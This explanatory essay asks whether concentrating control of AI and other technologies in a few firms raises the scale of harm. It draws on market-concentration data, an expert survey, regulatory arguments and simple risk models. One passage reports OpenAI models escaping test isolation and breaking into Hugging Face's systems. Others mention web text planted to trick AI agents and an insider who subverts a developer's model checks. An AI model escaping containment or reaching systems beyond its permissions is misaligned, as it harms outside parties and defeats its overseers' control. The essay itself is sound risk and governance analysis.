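# How concentration of control over powerful technologies in a few firms affects the scale of harm

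## The claim and the terms it uses

Concentration of control over a technology means that a few organisations decide how it works, who may have it and on what terms. Economists have mostly studied how concentration affects prices, profits and wages. A separate question is whether the harm a technology can do grows with the capability and market power of the organisations that control it, even when each of their products is safe on its own. The question arises for cloud software, banks, nuclear materials and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies build the strongest systems and hundreds of millions of people use them.

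### Three versions of the claim

People who say that concentration makes a technology more dangerous may mean different things. The weakest version of the claim is that when fewer organisations control the technology, one failure or decision can cause a larger loss in the worst case. A stronger version is that concentration raises expected harm, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its likelihood. The strongest version is that concentration raises expected harm however safe each product is, so the danger would grow as a company grew even if every system it sold passed every test.

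The worst-case version of the claim can be true while the other two are false. For example, one large operator might take more care than ten small ones would, so that expected harm falls even though its rare failure is a bigger disaster. The strongest version also requires that harm can occur without a defective product, such as when a company uses a working system against other people's interests.

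Scale of harm means the size of the loss if something goes wrong, which is separate from its likelihood. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected loss, $10 million, but a government or an insurer would prepare for them very differently.

Concentration could be dangerous in several ways. Customers who share a supplier may all lose service at once. This is an example of correlated failures, which tend to occur together because they share a cause. The people who run a powerful firm might use its technology to gain power. A firm might also cause losses larger than it can pay. If its managers expect the public to cover the rest, they face moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

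Concentration could also reduce harm through other mechanisms. Many rival developers may race one another and skimp on safety. Weakest-link risk, the risk that a single careless or hostile holder of a dangerous capability harms everyone, also grows as more organisations hold that capability. The balance between these effects matters for law as well. If the strongest version of the claim is right, rules about individual products leave a gap, and legislators would need entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of what it is or spends, regardless of its products' features.

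### Capability, market power and reach

A firm can have capability without market power, and vice versa. Capability is what an organisation can do with the technology it holds, including systems it has not released. Market power is a firm's ability to set terms because its customers have no good alternative.

The Dutch company ASML has market power but does not build frontier AI models. It is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips, as Akimitsu (2026) notes in a survey of the AI supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI is closer to the reverse, with a very capable model but little power over the people who use it. In July 2026 it announced Kimi-K3, which one independent index ranked third in the world a day later, according to the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models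 Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi-K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. A customer who dislikes Moonshot's terms can therefore run the same model on someone else's computers.

Reach is the number and importance of the people and services that depend on one supplier. The reach of AI as a whole is already large. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading systems each week at 700 million or more.

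AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The same skill can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. A similar problem arises in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

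### Measuring concentration

Researchers can measure concentration in sales, users, computing power or the ability to build the strongest systems. Whatever they count, the usual summary is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's share of the market, as a fraction. The index H runs from near 0, for many small firms, to 1, for a single firm. Ten equal firms hold 0.1 each, so H = 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent give H = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the largest of these three has half the sales but contributes about two thirds of the index. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same value, which is ten in the first market and about 2.6 in the second.

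American competition authorities multiply the index by 10,000, which turns these results into 1,000 and 3,800. Since 2023 they have treated a market above 1,800 (0.18 on the smaller scale) as highly concentrated. The previous threshold, set in 2010, was 2,500.

A high index does not prove market power. Akimitsu, drawing on a long debate among economists, explains that a firm may hold a large share because it is more efficient, and that whether a market appears concentrated often depends on how the researcher defines it. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, whom he cites, found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. The index is most informative where customers cannot find a substitute for a supplier's product. It also does not measure capability, so a company's best system adds nothing to its market share if the company keeps it in-house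 and does not sell it.

### Owning, operating, deciding and supplying

Several organisations often share control of a technology, as with the computing power used by frontier developers, the companies that build AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. Most of these developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project from Epoch AI, which researches AI progress. Epoch AI therefore keeps a separate count of who uses the chips, which it launched in September 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

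A firm can also use chips without controlling them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that in such arrangements the developer may be unable to move the chips to research. Google owns a great deal of computing power but, according to Epoch AI, splits it among its laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers.

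Another power is deciding who may use a technology, which someone can do without owning or operating anything. The developer of a closed model decides who gets an account. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can undo the release. Governments can also restrict access, as China did when it began requiring licences to export gallium, a metal that some chips require, in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

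Gallium also illustrates the power of a supplier whose input others cannot replace. As Akimitsu explains, if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. An input that makes up a hundredth of the cost could therefore double in price and add only about 1 percent. But if the supply stops, nobody can make the product at any price. A supplier with small revenues may thus be able to do very large damage, and ranking firms by sales would not reveal this.

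### Who holds frontier AI in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading developers also have stronger models they have not released, so comparisons of public products understate their lead.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's count in May. The gap on its general capability index was about as wide as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai leading the open-weight models. The British government's AI institute found a similar gap of four to seven months, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The closed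 models' lead is therefore short, and users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model once they have it.

Market shares are harder to establish. Trout and colleagues, writing for insurers, state that three providers account for over 80 percent of "deployments". Their source, a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, covers a much narrower market. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) report the survey in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. They asked roughly 500 American business decision-makers which models their companies' software uses, then weighted the answers by the size of each application to estimate spending. Anthropic's estimated share was 40 percent, OpenAI's 27 and Google's 21, for a total of 88 percent. These shares exclude consumer chatbots.

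It also matters who does the measuring. Menlo Ventures is a substantial investor in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending on AI models at about 56 percent, The Decoder reported. In both surveys a few firms take most of the money, but the leading firm is different. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) warns against mixing Menlo's usage shares with figures from the payments company Ramp, which count paid subscriptions on corporate cards.

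*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures concentration in the model market by counting relationships between organisations, and notes that revenue shares would probably give a higher index. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) covers language-model services, where the index was 0.46 at the start of 2023 and fell by 54 percent over the next three years. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent in that period, though the top four firms still held 81 percent. The paper classes the market as "moderately concentrated", which fits the old American threshold, but the market is still highly concentrated under the threshold in force since 2023.

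| What the index counts | Herfindahl index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships of organisations in AI models, 2026 | 0.04 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | 0.05 | Akimitsu |
| Use of models through the platform OpenRouter, July 2026 | 0.11 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | 0.14 | Akimitsu |
| Language-model services, early 2026 | about 0.21 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
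| Business spending on access to models, 2025 | at least 0.28 | calculated from Tully and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, 2025 | 0.42 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 0.81 | Akimitsu |
| Extreme-ultraviolet chip-printing machines | 1.00 | Akimitsu |

For models alone, the index varies about sevenfold depending on what one counts. The OpenRouter figure is low partly because the platform passes requests on to many companies' models, which attracts users who are willing to switch. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of its traffic in July 2026. Business spending is probably the better guide to how many companies would suffer if one developer's service failed, but neither figure measures who could build the most dangerous system.

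Concentration is clearer further up the supply chain. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI.

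Akimitsu also credits a single company with about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the processors that do the calculations. That figure is hard to reconcile with the ownership data. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* shows that Google holds around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and that its own chips provide about three quarters of that. Google's designs would then make up nearly a fifth of the total. The 86 percent may count only chips on sale to other firms.

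### What 272 experts expected

A survey of expert opinion shows how unsettled the central question is, though such surveys are a poor substitute for evidence of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025.

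The study covered 24 risks, and participants judged the severity only of those on which they declared expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a lasting authoritarian takeover. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before, and once assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

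Power centralisation and competition between developers ranked among the five most severe risks, with mean severities of 3.47 and 3.49 out of 5.

| Risk | Experts who declared expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

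The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the panel did not rank either racing or power centralisation as the greater danger. It expected countermeasures to help more against racing than against power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger falls may partly reflect higher starting points, but that cannot explain this difference, because power centralisation started higher and fell less. One participant suggested that practical countermeasures target safety rather than competition, and that antitrust cases move slowly.

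The percentages deserve little weight as forecasts. Participants were specialists in AI risk without a tested record of prediction, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters. Some participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. About 79 percent of all participants came from Europe or North America. The scale also ranks a million deaths and a global collapse of democracy as equally bad, so two experts could give the same percentage with very different events in mind.

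The categories fit the claim about concentration only loosely. The panel took power centralisation to include unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so a respondent who feared inequality could rate that risk highly without believing that a larger firm makes a larger accident possible. Competitive dynamics covered states as well as companies. The panel also rated each risk separately, although a policy on one may well change the other. For instance, merging several developers into one might slow the race but leave more power with whoever runs the merged company.

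## Why safe products do not make a safe firm

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that some of the danger from frontier AI lies outside developers' products, which means a firm could be dangerous even if its products are safe. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. On the basis of this claim, they want legislators to rely mainly on entity-based regulation for large AI developers, though a reader could accept the claim without accepting the proposal.

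A product test, for this purpose, is any examination of a single model or system. Testers may measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming. The argument has four premises:

1. A product test covers one system, set up in one way, at one time.
2. What a firm does after the test can make a safe system dangerous.
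3. A firm can cause harm through things it does not sell, such as research secrets, internal tools and its employees' access to both.
4. Systems that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

A firm could therefore remain dangerous even if all its products passed their tests. This conclusion includes no estimate of how much danger remains after the tests and no claim about the firm's size.

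### Drugs and banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan support the point about later conduct by comparing medicines with financial services. A drug takes years to develop, and the process changes little from year to year, so American regulators can examine drugs one at a time. Once a company has shipped a pill, what it does afterwards usually can't make that pill riskier. A bank, by contrast, provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. For example, the terms of a savings account may stay the same while reckless lending elsewhere in the bank puts the customer's money at risk.

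A closed AI model resembles the savings account, because the developer runs it and can change it at any time. One result is what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call configuration drift, in which the underlying model stays the same but the developer relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or rewrites the standing instructions, so the earlier test no longer describes what customers are using. Outsiders also change the risk by finding new ways around a model's safeguards or planting text on web pages to trick AI agents that read it. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", and that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring.

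Ball and Ramakrishnan overstate this contrast. A drug company can contaminate its next batch, which is why drug regulators also inspect factories. Open-weight models are more like a pill that has already shipped, since the developer's later mistakes and repairs cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded. The comparison with banks also shows only that a product may become unsafe after it is tested, and a regulator might catch this by repeating the test every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan need their other examples, which are mostly hypothetical, to show that a firm can do harm even when none of its products is at fault.

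### A stolen secret

Suppose a developer discovers a much better way to train models but guards it badly, and a foreign adversary steals the method and uses it to build powerful models of its own. Capability tests and red-teaming of the developer's models would miss this, because the theft does not change those models and the harm comes from the adversary's models.

Very large companies do lose such secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information, was found guilty in a federal trial in January 2026, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors said the material described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. In August the judge upheld the verdicts for theft of trade secrets but threw out seven counts of economic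 espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A developer may protect its public service well and its research files poorly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of the public service would then understate the risk, since a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the safeguards applied to customers. The Ding case supports the part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's example in which the secret is stolen, but the part in which the thief builds something dangerous with it remains hypothetical.

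### A saboteur on the staff

A developer might also fail to vet its employees, and one of them might sabotage the internal systems that keep its work safe. Outside red-teamers would not detect this by testing the firm's products as long as the products behaved normally. The firm's own tests could even increase the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an insider who secretly takes over a developer's checks for worrying behaviour in its models. The resulting safety report would be false, and managers who relied on it might release a dangerous model or give it more access inside the company.

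In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room (ABC News, 2026, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The charge is eavesdropping, not sabotage, but the alleged method required only physical access to a room, which no evaluation of ChatGPT would cover.

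### A model that trades for its owner

In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer keeps a powerful model in-house and uses it to make money on the financial markets. A pre-release test would never take place, because the firm does not release the model. Testing the firm's public models instead could be misleading. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs. Brundage and colleagues use "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining a firm's best-behaved system and assuming the rest are like it.

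Even a test of the trading model itself would miss much of the risk, which also depends on the firm's trading strategy, its staff and the other models it connects to this one. The model might do exactly what its owner wanted while other investors bore the losses.

This example supports rules for organisations less strongly than the theft and sabotage examples do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule about using AI in financial markets could deal with some of the risk and would also cover other companies that did the same thing.

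Internal use may come to matter more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that developers will use their most advanced future systems internally first. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers such use.

A model that was unavailable to customers has already harmed an outside company. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes much of the activity to a research model used only internally. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and it concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. *OpenAI had warnings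 before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The incident shows that a rule triggered by release can come too late, and that a firm can carry out testing dangerously. It is not an example of a dangerous firm with safe products, because those models were clearly unsafe.

### Two models that are harmless apart

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models. One can carry out complex tasks on its own but lacks unpublished data about creating biological threats. The other is much weaker but has some of that data. Both could pass a test for dangerous biological capability, the strong model because it lacks the data and the weak model because it lacks the skill. Someone who connected them might have both the skill and the data, a danger that testing each model separately misses.

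The same danger would exist if two companies sold these models, because a customer could buy access to both and connect them. The developer can do more than a customer when it holds models that it does not sell, or when its staff can use the models without the usual safeguards. The example shows that testing each product separately is not enough, but the danger is specific to the firm only when outsiders could not assemble the same combination.

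### Could better product tests close the gap?

Testers could respond to the biological example by testing the two models together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A firm with n systems has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, so 20 systems make 190 pairs and over a million groups. Sensible testers would reduce the work by starting with the few systems that hold dangerous knowledge. But the firm keeps changing its systems, and it may run dozens or hundreds of small models as a team. Tests that covered all of this, along with the firm's real tools and permissions, would amount to an examination of the firm.

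Better product tests would do even less to prevent theft and sabotage. Legislators could regulate dangerous secrets directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be hard to describe the relevant algorithms in advance, and that trying to do so might give foreign adversaries valuable information. A general duty to protect research and vet staff would avoid that problem. But this duty would attach to an activity, so it could apply to organisations of any size that carried it out. Showing that a risk lies outside the product therefore does not show that large firms need special rules.

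Methods for examining a whole company are also unfinished. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The lowest is a review of one system that typically takes a few weeks, and the highest involves continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They agree with Ball and Ramakrishnan that the company is the most important thing to examine, but both men are among Brundage's many co-authors, so this is not independent support.

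### From "the firm matters" to "the larger firm is more dangerous"

None of these examples depends on the firm's size. A start-up with thirty employees can lose a secret, hire a saboteur or connect two models that it should have kept apart. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a related objection to rules based on a developer's characteristics. The rules may overlook small organisations, many of which can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. They may also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

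Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the leading developers would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They maintain that such rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would bring their own risks, but they admit they have no very good answer for how to handle other developers.

The claim about size also assumes that some factor that worsens harm grows with the firm, and that the firm's precautions do not grow enough to offset it. Possible factors are the firm's capability, its freedom from outside restraint and the number of people who depend on it.

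A thief gains more from the developer with the best methods than from one that is years behind, and a saboteur can do more damage where the internal systems are more powerful. But a small firm may be very capable, as Moonshot AI is, and a large one can afford better security. OpenAI said its own models helped it work out who had planted the recorder. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have lost research secrets and think many other cases probably remain hidden. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether precautions keep pace with capability or compare the rate of theft at large and small firms.

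Kwon and Casper point out that a product on sale attracts user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while internal use attracts none of these. That is true of small firms as well. Size would weaken the restraint that outside scrutiny places on a firm if a rich company could afford to keep its best model in-house while a poorer one had to sell access to survive. Market power would weaken it if customers had no alternative supplier after a scandal. Both effects are plausible, but large companies also attract more attention from journalists, regulators and courts, which tends to restrain them more.

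The most direct link is between size and dependants, since a firm with more customers can harm more people when it fails. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. An attack on it could make many other systems malfunction, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Problems could also spread inside the developer, for instance if it used a model with hidden faults to build new models or to monitor its own security. A single failure of this kind at a small supplier would reach fewer people, but if ten small suppliers served the same customers, there would be ten firms that could fail.

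## How the number of firms changes the likelihood and size of a loss

Whether ten small suppliers are safer than one large one depends on how fast harm grows with the size of a failure, whether the suppliers tend to fail together, and whether a failure at one of them can hurt everybody. Three small models show how much each condition matters. Their probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for any real industry.

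### Customers divided among several firms

Suppose several firms provide the same service, and firm i has a share sᵢ of the users. Each year, each firm fails with probability p, independently of the others, and all the users of a failed firm lose the service. Let L be the fraction of all users who lose it.

Firm i adds sᵢ to the loss with probability p, so its average contribution is p × sᵢ. The shares add up to 1, so the average of L is p however the users are divided. The variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around the average, does depend on the division. Each firm contributes p(1 − p)sᵢ² to it, and the sum of the squared shares is the Herfindahl index H:

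average of L = p

variance of L = p(1 − p)H

If each firm independently has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, an average of 1 percent of users lose service each year, whether there is one firm or ten. With one firm, all users lose service in an average of one year in 100. With ten firms that each serve a tenth of users, at least one firm fails in 9.6 percent of years, but two or more fail in only about 0.4 percent.

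The worst case is therefore much worse with one firm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) measure this kind of danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In the worst 1 percent of years, the single firm's failure affects all users, while the ten firms' failures affect about 14 percent on average. But if harm is proportional to the number of users affected, expected harm is the same in both markets, so the claim that concentration increases harm is true only of the worst case.

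Expected harm does depend on concentration if large losses are disproportionately bad. When one of ten hospital software systems stops, patients can go to hospitals that use another, but when every hospital's system stops they have nowhere to go. A simple way to represent this is to let harm equal L², so that cutting off all users is 100 times as bad as cutting off a tenth of them. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

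expected harm = p² + p(1 − p)H

At p = 1 percent, the formula gives 0.0100 for one firm and about 0.0011 for ten equal firms. For a single firm it reduces to p, so a monopolist would have to cut its failure rate to 0.11 percent, about a ninth of the ten firms' rate, to match their result.

The assumption that harm grows with the square of the loss is convenient, but some harms grow more slowly than the loss does. For example, if every failure requires an investigation that costs the same no matter how many users were affected, ten firms will generate ten times the investigation costs of one.

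### Failures with a common cause

Firms may fail together because they run the same software, hire from the same small pool of experts or buy from the same supplier. Let r be the correlation between any two firms' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the firms always fail together. The average loss does not change, but H in the formula becomes

H + r(1 − H)

With ten equal firms and r = 0.6, this comes to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and expected harm is about 0.0064. Splitting the monopoly now removes 36 percent of the expected harm, compared with 89 percent when failures are independent. A monopolist that failed only about a third less often than each of the ten firms would be as safe as all ten together.

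Adding more firms barely reduces expected harm. For n equal firms the expression is r + (1 − r)/n, which never falls below r, so even a thousand firms would have expected harm of 0.0060. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, derive the same floor for AI models that trade in a simulated market. In their tests, the floor was about half the variance of a single model.

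The risk in this model depends on the number of systems that can fail independently, which may differ from the number of companies. Competing developers may depend on a more concentrated layer of suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* gives a concentration index of 0.054 for hardware and computing, compared with 0.036 for models. A single company can also run several systems. Trout and colleagues point out that AI providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, so a fault in one family need not stop the whole provider. In this model, a firm with ten equal systems would be as safe as ten firms if those systems failed independently.

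Failures can also spread from one firm to another, which the formula leaves out. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, examine a large population of AI agents that share tools and login credentials, so that an attacker who controls one agent may reach others. Let β be the average number of further agents that each compromised agent infects. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it may reach a fraction S of the whole population, where

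S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At β = 1.5, S is about 58 percent. Dividing the agents into m isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to S/m, though an attacker who enters every group at once can reach 58 percent. If a regulator broke up a company but the new firms kept using the same credentials, the danger of a large outbreak would hardly change. The original company could reduce that danger more by isolating its systems from one another.

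### How large firms move whole economies

The same arithmetic appears in research on why economies boom and slump. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that one company's good or bad luck can affect a whole country's economy if the largest companies are large enough. Economists had long assumed that it hardly matters in a country with millions of companies. If a typical firm's growth varies by 12 percent a year, independently of the others, a million equal firms would make gross domestic product (GDP) vary by 12 percent divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012 percent. Actual GDP variation is around 1 percent or more.

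Firm sizes are extremely unequal and roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half as large as the largest, the third is a third as large, and so on. In Gabaix's formula, the variation in GDP equals the variation of a typical firm multiplied by the square root of the Herfindahl index. For a million firms that follow Zipf's law, the formula typically gives about 1.4 percent, over 100 times the result for firms of equal size.

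Shocks to individual large firms can move the whole economy even when concentration is too low to concern a competition authority. Gabaix measured each large American firm's share as its sales divided by GDP, and found a Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared shares) of about 0.003 for 2008, the square root of which is 5.3 percent. He calculated that this was enough to make national productivity vary by 0.63 percent a year, and GDP by about 1.7 percent once employment and investment had responded.

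A strike at General Motors in 1970 shows how one firm can affect a national economy. The strike lasted ten weeks, and the company's sales, which had equalled about 2.5 percent of GDP the year before, fell by 31 percent that year. Gabaix estimates that the company's troubles directly took about half a percentage point off American GDP, in a year when growth was 3 points below its average. From 1952 to 2008, unusual productivity growth at the 100 largest firms explained about a third of the variation in national growth. He calls this evidence tentative, because it is hard to tell whether a large firm affected the economy or the reverse. Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2018), in *Debunking the granular origins of aggregate fluctuations*, also question his reading of these events as shocks to productivity.

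Gabaix's main calculation assumes that large and small firms are equally volatile, much as the model of divided customers gives every firm the same p. Yeh (2021), in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?*, tested this assumption with confidential census data on all American employers and found that larger firms grow much more steadily. Allowing for this, he concluded that shocks to individual firms explain at most 15 percent of the American economy's ups and downs, compared with about 35 percent in earlier studies.

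Steadiness therefore offsets more than half, but not all, of the effect of size here. Most events in this research are ordinary business setbacks and successes, such as strikes and new car models. A large firm with steady sales may still be as likely as a small one to have a rare disaster.

### When any one holder can harm everyone

Dividing users among firms limits the damage only if each firm's failure stays with its own users. A laboratory that releases a dangerous pathogen can harm people who have never dealt with it. This is weakest-link risk. If each of n holders has an independent probability q of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one does so is

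1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 1 percent, the chance of the disaster is 1 percent with one holder and 9.6 percent with ten. If these are annual chances and nothing changes, the chance over a decade is 9.6 percent with one holder and 63 percent with ten. Each of the ten holders would have to be about ten times as careful as the single holder to bring their combined risk down to the single holder's level.

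A single holder can still be the more dangerous arrangement. Suppose it causes the disaster with probability Q and the damage is D₁, while the damage when one of many holders causes it is Dₙ. The single holder is worse if

Q × D₁ > [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] × Dₙ

If ten holders each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and every disaster would do equal damage, a single holder is safer only if its chance of causing one, Q, is below 9.6 percent. A government that gave sole control to an organisation with a 10 percent chance would be slightly worse off than with the ten holders. If the single holder's chance is also 1 percent, it is the worse choice only if its disaster would do more than 9.6 times as much damage. That could happen if rivals with the same technology would have been able to stop the disaster or repair the damage.

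Correlation has the opposite effect here from the one it has when firms divide customers. If ten holders always make the same mistake at the same time, they are no more likely to cause a disaster than one holder. In an intermediate case, all ten would succeed or fail together with probability r and otherwise succeed or fail independently, so the correlation between any two would be r.

| Correlation between ten firms | Expected harm if they divide the customers (one firm: 0.0100) | Chance of disaster if any one can harm everyone (one firm: 1.0%) |
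|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 | 9.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.0064 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 1.0% |

In both columns, correlated failures make ten firms behave more like one. This is harmful if the firms were kept separate to contain failures, but it helps if each additional firm was another possible source of disaster.

### Well-meaning mistakes

A careful, well-meaning holder of a powerful technology can still do harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each independently estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. The person with the most favourable estimate effectively decides for the group, and in a large group that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom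 and colleagues call this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

In the model, the step has a true value V, and each person estimates it with a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose V is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the step is worthwhile. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten.

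Australia's rabbits are one historical example. In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, and many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Giving one person sole control reduces the chance of a mistake to 16 percent, while a majority vote among five people reduces it to about 3 percent, because at least three of them would have to wrongly favour the step. Having many people judge the question therefore makes a mistake less likely, and the danger comes from letting any one of them act alone. A vote works only if the losers cannot or will not go ahead anyway, which is hard to ensure when each of them already holds the technology.

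People can also correct for the curse without talking to one another. Each can ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it less favourably, and act only if their original estimate passes a higher bar. If true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make this calculation, and suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to existing laws or customs.

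The same reasoning applies when any one of many people can block a project. One person who underestimates a good project's value can stop it, so adding people with a veto makes excessive caution more likely.

The main objection is historical, since many advances began with someone who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in reply, defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance did good. Neither reply shows that acting alone is usually harmful. The model is most persuasive for irreversible steps, because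 the rest of the group cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

### When harm grows faster than capability

In both models so far, every firm has the same chance of failure. A third model lets the danger from a firm depend on its capability. In this model, a firm with capability c causes expected harm k × cᵃ, where k is a constant and the exponent a determines how fast harm grows with capability. Doubling capability doubles expected harm if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

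Now divide a fixed total capability C equally among n firms. Each has C/n, so together they cause

n × k(C/n)ᵃ = kCᵃ × n^(1 − a)

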